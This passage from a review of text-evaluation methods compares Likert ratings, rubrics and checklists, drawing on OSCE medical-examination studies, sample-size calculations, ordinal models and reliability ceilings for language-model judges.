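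The choice of texts also affects how this result compares with the legal one. The intended answer was the longer text in nearly every legal comparison, which helped anyone judging by overall impression. *RubricBench* favoured pairs in which the longer, more polished text was the wrong answer, and that selection helps people working from a list of requirements. Neither collection resembles an ordinary batch of texts, where extra length sometimes reflects quality and is sometimes padding.

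Even a good rubric detects some differences more easily than others. *AD4EDU* (2026) tested a rubric for spoken descriptions of university lectures for blind and partially sighted students, using pairs that differed in one category of quality. The rubric located the defect in more than 85% of pairs for five categories but in only 62.1% for redundancy, probably because a sentence is redundant only in relation to the rest of the text. Physicians had the same difficulty when they rated the relevance of single sentences.

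### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing a patient or stitching a wound on a model. An examiner scores them with a checklist, a global rating scale or both. A checklist is effectively an atomic rubric. On a global rating scale, the examiner rates degrees of quality, usually for several items. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* and found that global scales had six items on average and checklists 19. Most of the global scales also described observable behaviour for their points, so they resemble a short set of well-anchored Likert ratings more than a single overall mark.

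The best-known evidence for global ratings comes from Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*. They examined 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, at eight stations. Two surgeons watched each station. One completed a checklist and then a global scale, while the other completed only the global scale, so that the study could test whether completing a checklist first improves the global rating.

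The table compares several kinds of reliability. Scores are consistent across stations if candidates who do well at one tend to do well at the others.

| | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Across stations, Regehr and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.85 alone, 0.89 after a checklist |
| Across stations, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between examiners, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.78 |

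The global scales look better in the first three rows partly for reasons other than more accurate judging. Almost all the studies with several stations used the same global form throughout but a new checklist for each task, which makes checklist scores less consistent. The 0.92 between items may partly be a halo effect. When examiners scored the same performance, the two formats were about equally reliable.

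This research uses training level as an outside standard for judging the scores. In the surgical study, checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in how long residents had been training. Adding the same examiner's global rating raised the figure to 71%, so the rating contained information about experience that the checklist did not. Regehr and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. Those evaluations are a more convincing standard than training level, because a surgeon who recognises a senior resident may expect a better performance, and years of training are only a rough guide to skill. Completing a checklist first did not make the global ratings reliably better.

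Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) turned this into a general warning in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, and medical educators largely came to accept it. In 2019 Wood and Pugh pointed out that the evidence came mainly from two psychiatry stations. They examined internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training at 27 stations. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings increased equally with training. Only one station showed an increase in ratings but not in checklist scores.

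The review by Ilgen and colleagues also found that both formats usually separated levels of training about equally well, and that when one did better, it was typically the global scale. However, the same examiner completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, and the studies often didn't report the order. An examiner who has just ticked 19 items will naturally let them influence the overall rating, and the reverse is possible too. This could make the formats look more alike than they are.

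Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, avoided the problem by using separate groups. At the same eight stations, examiners assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable, both between examiners and across stations, and correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. Of these medical studies, this is the closest to a direct comparison of a single Likert rating with a rubric, and the checklist's extra detail brought no measurable benefit.

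How well a checklist works seems to depend on the task. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports a reliability of 0.99 between observers for a 22-item list. The list also distinguished three levels of surgical experience, most clearly novices from the rest. Scrubbing and putting on gloves have a correct procedure, so an observer can see whether somebody has followed it. Emergency care leaves more room for judgement. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability, and its scores correlated at 0.14 with a knowledge test, compared with 0.27 for the global rating. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

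Some of the checklists' problems may come from allowing only yes-or-no answers. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes a test of 45 physicians performing heart scans, scored with a global rating and a checklist that had five-point items. Both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable.

These examiners watched people perform tasks, mostly technical procedures, and Ilgen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to tasks that depend on thinking. Judging a therapy note or a legal memo is even less like what these examiners did. The medical evidence makes it hard to argue that an overall rating must lose information about quality, but it doesn't show that experts' overall ratings of text will be just as good.

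### Can experts see what no list contains?

Defenders of overall judgement argue that quality is partly *tacit*, meaning that experts can recognise it but can't fully specify it beforehand. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes this argument about creative writing. Rubric writers choose their criteria in advance, but a good piece of work may succeed in a way they never considered. Adding up separate scores also misses how the parts work together. For example, a legal brief might contain two well-supported arguments that contradict each other. Both could earn full marks on a rubric, but an experienced litigator would see at once that the contradiction weakened the brief.

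A related complaint in medicine is that checklists reward thoroughness. A novice who asks every question on the list gets every tick, while an experienced doctor may skip half the questions because the first few answers were enough. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, thought examinations had not taken account of how experts' style differs, so they filmed students, residents and family physicians interviewing simulated patients to find out what the differences were. Better lists can meet part of this objection. According to Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, checklists have moved away from plain yes-or-no items towards key features, which can carry different weights.

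Some evidence suggests that comparison helps most with qualities that are hard to define. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated paintings and also chose between pairs of them, and they agreed more when choosing. The gain in agreement was largest for overall quality, followed by *yijing*, roughly the mood or world a painting evokes, and smallest for colour. But greater agreement could also mean that the experts were responding to the same superficial feature.

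The main reply to the tacit-quality argument is that an expert who can't say why one text is better may have noticed something subtle, but may also just like a long and well-presented answer. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used only surface features such as word count, sentence length, headings and lists. It predicted the lawyers' choices with an accuracy of 0.67, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that experts comparing machine-written research surveys let headings and section titles influence their view of the content. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compared answers to clinical cases in pairs, the winning answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse on criteria vital to safety. The therapists who gave high faithfulness ratings to sections in which they had marked half the sentences as errors may be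 another example.

Rubrics can still favor longer texts, which have more chances to satisfy each criterion. When model judges scored medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), longer answers got higher rubric scores as well as better rankings. For the same reason, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench scores both with and without an adjustment for length. There is less evidence about human raters, but crowd workers also found more of the listed facts in longer news summaries.

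In the legal study, the most experienced lawyers gained least from comparative judgement, although they should have gained most if its advantage came from tacit knowledge. Among lawyers with 20 or more years of practice, comparisons matched the intended order 56% of the time and rubrics 51%. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74% and 56%. This is weak evidence, because the senior group had only seven lawyers and the result has more than one explanation. Senior lawyers may care less about length, which would have lowered their agreement with an intended order that ranked longer answers higher. They may also have a different idea of good legal work from the one in the prompt, in which case defensible opinions were counted as errors.

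Testing whether experts recognise tacit quality or rely on polish would require texts of equal length that differ in a real quality the rubric doesn't list. For example, one text could propose a sound strategy and the other a subtly self-defeating one. Experts should prefer the better text if they recognise tacit quality, but do no better than chance if they rely on polish. Adding a group that gives each text a plain rating from 1 to 5 would help show whether the benefit comes from comparing texts or from making any overall judgement.

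## Effects on system comparisons and automatic judges

Teams usually score generated text to learn which of two systems writes better, or whether a program can replace human annotators. Random disagreement between annotators makes both questions harder to answer. The choice between Likert ratings and a rubric therefore matters mostly because of how much disagreement each produces. A wide spread of scores does not in itself help answer either question.

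### How many texts a comparison needs

Suppose a team scores n texts from each of two systems, and the true gap between their averages is d pooled standard deviations. Chance makes the measured gap vary from one study to another, with a standard deviation of √(2 ÷ n) in the same unit. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and want 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Both conditions hold if d is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, times √(2 ÷ n). Solving for n gives

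n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Llama's therapy notes and the therapists' notes differed in conciseness by 0.62 standard deviations with the rubric and 0.81 with Likert ratings. Detecting these differences takes about 41 notes from each source with the rubric and 24 with Likert ratings. The Likert ratings could still distinguish the two sources despite clustering near 5, because clustering shrinks the standard deviation as well as the raw difference.

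These numbers are rough, because a margin of error of ±0.4 on a gap of 0.62 means the team might need anything from 16 to 325 notes. Telling the two models apart would be much harder. Their completeness scores differed by only 0.21 with the rubric and 0.28 on the Likert scale, and the two schemes ranked the models in opposite order. Detecting gaps that small would take about 356 notes per model with the rubric and 200 with the Likert scale. At $190 per evaluated note, the larger study would cost about $135,000.

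The formula is for unpaired scores, but all three sources wrote about the same 50 sessions, so a researcher can compare their scores session by session and remove the effect of some sessions being easier to write up. If two sources' scores for the same session have correlation ρ and equal standard deviations, the number of sessions needed falls to 15.7 × (1 − ρ) ÷ d². With ρ at 0.5, it falls from 41 to 21. The formula also covers only the chance error that comes from the texts. If a small panel happens to favour one system's style, scoring more texts won't correct that.

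When annotators disagree more, more texts are needed to detect a difference between two systems. The measured standardized difference, d, equals its true value multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability within each system, so a scheme with a reliability of 0.4 needs twice as many texts as one with 0.8. This helps in deciding whether a finer scheme is worth the extra time. In the medical-answer study, physicians took nearly twice as long to rate an answer's sentences as to rate the whole answer, so sentence ratings would have to be nearly twice as reliable to compare systems equally well for the same physician time.

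### When the steps between marks are uneven

So far the calculations have treated marks as numbers with equal steps between them. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested an alternative called an ordered probit model. It assumes that an annotator has a continuous impression of quality, and that a set of thresholds divides this impression into marks:

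chance of mark k = Φ(threshold above k − quality) − Φ(threshold below k − quality)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The full model also accounts for differences between annotators and between texts, much like the Rasch model described earlier.

An invented example shows why the thresholds matter. Three systems have average qualities of 0, 1 and 2. Annotators give a text a 5 if its quality is above 0, and a 4 if it is above −1 but not above 0.

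| System | Quality | 3 or lower | 4 | 5 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 4.34 |
| B | 1 | 2% | 14% | 84% | 4.82 |
| C | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 4.98 |

B is as far ahead of A as C is ahead of B, yet the average marks differ by 0.48 between A and B and by 0.16 between B and C. (The averages count every mark of 3 or lower as a 3.) An ordinal model can recover the equal steps from the percentages, although its estimate for C would depend on a few marks below 5. It can't distinguish between two individual texts that everyone gave a 5.

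Howcroft and Rieser simulated comparisons of two systems, using settings estimated from existing evaluations, most of which used crowd workers. They varied the number of texts per system (50, 100 or 500), the ratings per text (3 or 10), the amount of disagreement and the size of the gap between the systems, running 100 simulated experiments for each combination. An ordinal model detected the gap more often than a standard linear model did, especially when the gap was small and the ratings noisy. With 50 texts per system, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

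The ordinal model doubled the value of every rating in the simulation, but the gain may be smaller with real data. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave that model an advantage. Every simulated comparison also included a true difference, so the experiment doesn't show how often each model would report a difference that didn't exist. The practical warning is still sound, because nine of the 12 differences between systems that Howcroft and Rieser estimated from real data were below 0.46 on the model's quality scale. A study with 100 texts and three ratings each would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of about 0.46 with 80% power, unless its annotators were unusually consistent.

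Rubric totals don't have equal steps either, since some criteria matter more than others. A similar model can analyse the separate yes-or-no answers.

### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

Researchers usually validate a model judge by correlating its scores with human scores. Errors in the human scores limit this correlation, even for a judge that measures quality perfectly:

highest possible correlation = √reliability of the human scores

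Averaging more annotators raises the ceiling. If one annotator's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k annotators has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows how much this can matter for ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.14. The ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

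For the completeness of therapy notes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 with Likert ratings and 0.52 with the rubric. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one therapist, the average of two therapists has a reliability of 0.15 with Likert ratings and 0.68 with the rubric. These reliabilities limit a judge's expected correlation with that average to 0.38 and 0.83, respectively. Shah and colleagues tested three language models as judges. The models' Likert ratings correlated at 0.34 to 0.36 with the therapists' Likert ratings, and their item-by-item rubric scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.58 with the therapists' rubric scores.

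At face value, these figures mean that the Likert judges came within a tenth of perfection and the rubric judges didn't, which is hard to believe. Alpha only approximates reliability here, and a simple check shows that 0.08 is too low. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the scores from a program that ignored the text and gave every note the average for its source would correlate with the therapists' Likert scores at 0.50 or more across all 150 notes, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.38.

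The table adds the alternative agreement estimates from the earlier analysis of these notes. It also includes the correlation expected between one further therapist and the average of the first two, which is a more realistic target than perfection. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) calculates this target as the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the average's reliability. In its spoken fluency data, from 80 raters, the ceiling was 0.99, but the target for one rater was 0.60, close to the 0.62 that raters achieved.

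| Therapists' labels | Agreement | Ceiling | One more therapist | Model judges, same scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, published alpha | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.34–0.36 |
| Likert, from squared differences | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.34–0.36 |
| Rubric, published alpha | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Rubric, allowing for common and rare items | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.44–0.58 |

With the alternative estimates, the rubric judges come closer to their ceiling than the Likert judges do to theirs, so the comparison reverses. Even these ceilings are probably too low, because the agreement figures are for single ticks or sections rather than the whole notes used in the correlations. A ceiling is useful only if it is calculated from the reliability of the scores that enter the correlation.

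### Which labels can a judge predict?

Comparing the same judge scores with both sets of human labels requires no estimate of reliability. The models' Likert scores for completeness correlated at 0.34 to 0.36 with the therapists' Likert ratings, but at 0.46 to 0.55 with their rubric scores. The therapists' rubric scores were therefore easier to predict, even for models that scored on a Likert scale.

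Having the model check each item brought no consistent further gain. The table gives correlations with the therapists' rubric scores.

| Judge | Completeness, items | Completeness, Likert | Conciseness, sentences | Conciseness, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Large V2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

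Shah and colleagues conclude that their rubric method achieves much higher correlations than Likert-style judging, which is true for conciseness, but for completeness the Likert scores of two of the three models had higher correlations. The Likert judges' instructions included the list of criteria, which may be why giving a single score reduced their correlations so little.

Part of these correlations comes from recognising a note's source. If the researchers pooled the notes from all three sources, differences between the sources' averages account for about 0.17 of Claude's 0.58 correlation with the rubric labels and at least 0.30 of its 0.34 correlation with the Likert labels. In that case, Claude's rubric scores must also have tracked differences among notes from the same source, but its Likert correlation is hardly evidence of that. For a clinic that wants a program to flag weak notes,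 the correlation within each source is more useful.

The results for faithfulness are more concerning. The models' Likert ratings correlated at 0.18 to 0.28 with the therapists' Likert ratings, but at −0.15 to −0.22 with the sentence checks. A team that validated its judge only on Likert labels might adopt one that tends to give higher ratings to notes with more unsupported sentences.

High reliability doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compared one judge with both panels that had rated the SummEval news summaries from 1 to 5. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' averages, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowd workers. The crowd's averages had a reliability of about 0.83, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.91. As the judge model grew 64-fold, its average correlation with the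 experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The experts' averages predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did.

The experts' agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 on their first marks to 0.71 on their final ones. They saw each other's first marks before giving their final ones, so some of that gain may be due to deference.

### One mark or many ticks from a model judge

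Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, compared holistic and rubric scoring with three model judges from different companies. Sixteen language models responded to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. In the holistic scheme, a judge reads a checklist for guidance and gives one mark from 1 to 10. In the rubric scheme, it answers yes or no to each of about 13 criteria per conversation, and a model's score is the percentage of criteria met. The researchers also tested a filtered rubric with 35% of the criteria removed.

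| | One mark | Full rubric | Filtered rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average rank correlation between judges | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average gap between neighbouring models, in points | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |

The judges ranked the models very similarly with single marks, and even more similarly with the full rubric. The full rubric didn't widen the gaps between models.

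Malaquias Junior and colleagues credit the filter with making the benchmark 47% more discriminating, but the whole increase could come from dividing by fewer criteria. The filter drops criteria that every model passes or every model fails, along with unstable ones and some on which the best models fail and the worst passes. A criterion that every model passes adds nothing to the difference between two models, but it increases the total that the difference is divided by. Cutting 12,920 criteria to 8,408 would widen every gap by 54% if none of the discarded criteria had distinguished the models. Random error in the scores would grow by the same proportion, so d would stay the same and a comparison would need just as many conversations.

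The perfect agreement on ranks is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used results from the same 16 models and three judges to choose which criteria to drop. A fairer test would apply the filtered list to new models. The full rubric's agreement on 14 of 16 ranks doesn't have this problem.

Agreement between judges could also come from a bias in the rubric they share. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three model answers, including its own, and every judge then ranked it first. With single marks, the Gemini judge had ranked a Gemini model first. The rubric may have replaced each judge's preferences with GPT-5.2's. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to future work. Human experts who share a rubric face the same risk of bias.

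In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2026), a judge reads a rubric but gives a single rating, which serves as the reward for training a small language model. The study didn't test the alternative of scoring each criterion and adding up the results, but its examples show that a single rating leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge. The rubric for one physiology question had two essential items, naming the hormone motilin and mentioning the migrating motor complex, a pattern of contractions in the gut. One answer included the first and omitted the second. One judge rated it 4.00 out of 5 and the other 2.63. The criteria were clear, but the judges had no fixed weights to determine how much to deduct for the omission.

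These two judges differed systematically. They disagreed by more than the researchers' limit on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the more generous in 99.6% of those cases. In the main experiments, with the rubric fixed, the trained model's HealthBench score ranged from 29.6% to 33.9% depending on the judge, compared with 25.7% before training.

Liu and colleagues also got finer scores without lengthening the scale. They weighted each mark by the probability the judge assigned to it, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 counts as 4.4. Using this method with two judges, and excluding from training the answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, raised the HealthBench score from 29.5% to 36.4%. A seven-point scale did no better than the five-point one. People can't report their probabilities this way, and the nearest equivalent is to average several experts' scores.

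### General and specific criteria

A rubric can be as coarse as a Likert scale. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had model judges score good and bad answers to HealthBench questions in four ways: with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria that many questions share, or with physicians' criteria for the particular question. The judges identified the good answer most accurately when they used the question-specific criteria. With general criteria, they often marked the same ones as met for both answers, which produced a tie. Because so few totals are possible, human annotators would often produce ties too.

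However, the test favoured specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a language model wrote the bad ones by following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. The bad answers therefore addressed the wrong requirements and should fail the question's own rubric, even if they pass as "accurate" or "complete". Choosing between two competent answers that both address the question is harder, as the lawyers' rubric scores showed.

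Dhole and Agichtein also had a language model write rubrics and scored the same human-written answers with each set of rubrics. The average score was 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics, −0.04 with rubrics the model wrote unaided, and 0.41 with rubrics it wrote after seeing ones for similar questions. An average rubric score therefore means little without the rubric, whoever does the scoring, which is a good reason not to compare percentages from different benchmarks.

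### Learning how each annotator uses the scale

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, tried to predict individual people's Likert ratings instead of an average. Their 24 annotators rated conversations between a user and a technical-support program, using eight specific questions and one about overall satisfaction, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. The annotators' overall ratings had very different distributions, so no single set of predicted ratings could match every annotator's.

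The method first uses a language model to assign probabilities to the possible answers to each question. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to predict one annotator's marks, with some weights shared by all annotators and some specific to that person. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings of 250 artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones.

On the real conversations, the language model's own satisfaction scores had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. The full method reduced the error to 0.42. Removing the personal weights raised the error to 0.60 and lowered the correlation with people's ratings from 0.35 to 0.20. This hurt accuracy more than removing almost any one of the eight questions.

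The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the published errors and correlations don't fit together. On the artificial conversations, the typical error and the correlation were both 0.40, and guessing the average gave an error of 0.82. A correlation of 0.40 can explain at most 16% of the variance, which would leave an error of about 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues say their method explains about three quarters of the variance. Unless they calculated the error and the correlation over different groupings of the ratings, one of the two must be wrong.

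In a further test, the network also received an annotator's own answers to the eight questions. Its predictions of that person's satisfaction then had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ratings, or 0.58 without weights specific to each annotator. Much of an overall rating was therefore predictable from answers to specific questions, but people differed in how they combined those answers or converted them into a rating. A rubric with a fixed formula removes this variation, including any that reflects a reasonable difference in priorities.

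### From model judges to human experts

Dropping unanimous criteria stretches the scores and general criteria produce ties whether a person or a program does the rating, because these effects are arithmetic. Findings about how a judge behaves are less likely to transfer between people and programs, and even an automatic judge that ranks texts as people do may exaggerate the differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of program texts before and after a language model had tidied them up. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between before and after was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores. If both sets of scores had the same standard deviation, a team that planned a human study from the judge's scores would include only about an eighth of the texts it needed. The study had only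 one human rater, however, so that person's scores may have been the unusual ones.

An automatic judge's low agreement with human labels can also mean that the annotators didn't follow the written criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 90 answers from HelpSteer2, where the instructions for "correctness" ask for a check of the facts. The human marks for correctness correlated at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A judge that follows the instructions and checks only the facts would score lower against such labels. Clustering of the human marks adds to the problem, because always guessing the same mark can match more labels exactly than a real judge does, as happened on this dataset.

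A low reliability figure is just as ambiguous. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that model judges had a reliability of 0.66 to 0.89 on HelpSteer2's helpfulness and complexity ratings, but 0.40 to 0.68 on coherence. The judges may be worse at assessing coherence, or the answers may differ less in coherence, since people gave most of them the top mark for it.

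*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strong the second effect can be. Zhu constructed 210 short answers, each with ten yes-or-no criteria whose correct verdicts were known. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong in the 180 usable cases. A common measure of how closely criteria vary together was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

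Unlike a reliability figure, the correct verdicts showed which way the judge erred and on which criteria. It ticked 10.4% of the criteria that an answer didn't meet and missed only 0.1% of those it did, and five of the 130 criteria produced 25 of its 85 errors. Human experts may well err in the other direction, for instance by overlooking an item in a long note. A team could test this by mixing in a few notes with items deliberately added or removed and counting both kinds of error for each criterion.
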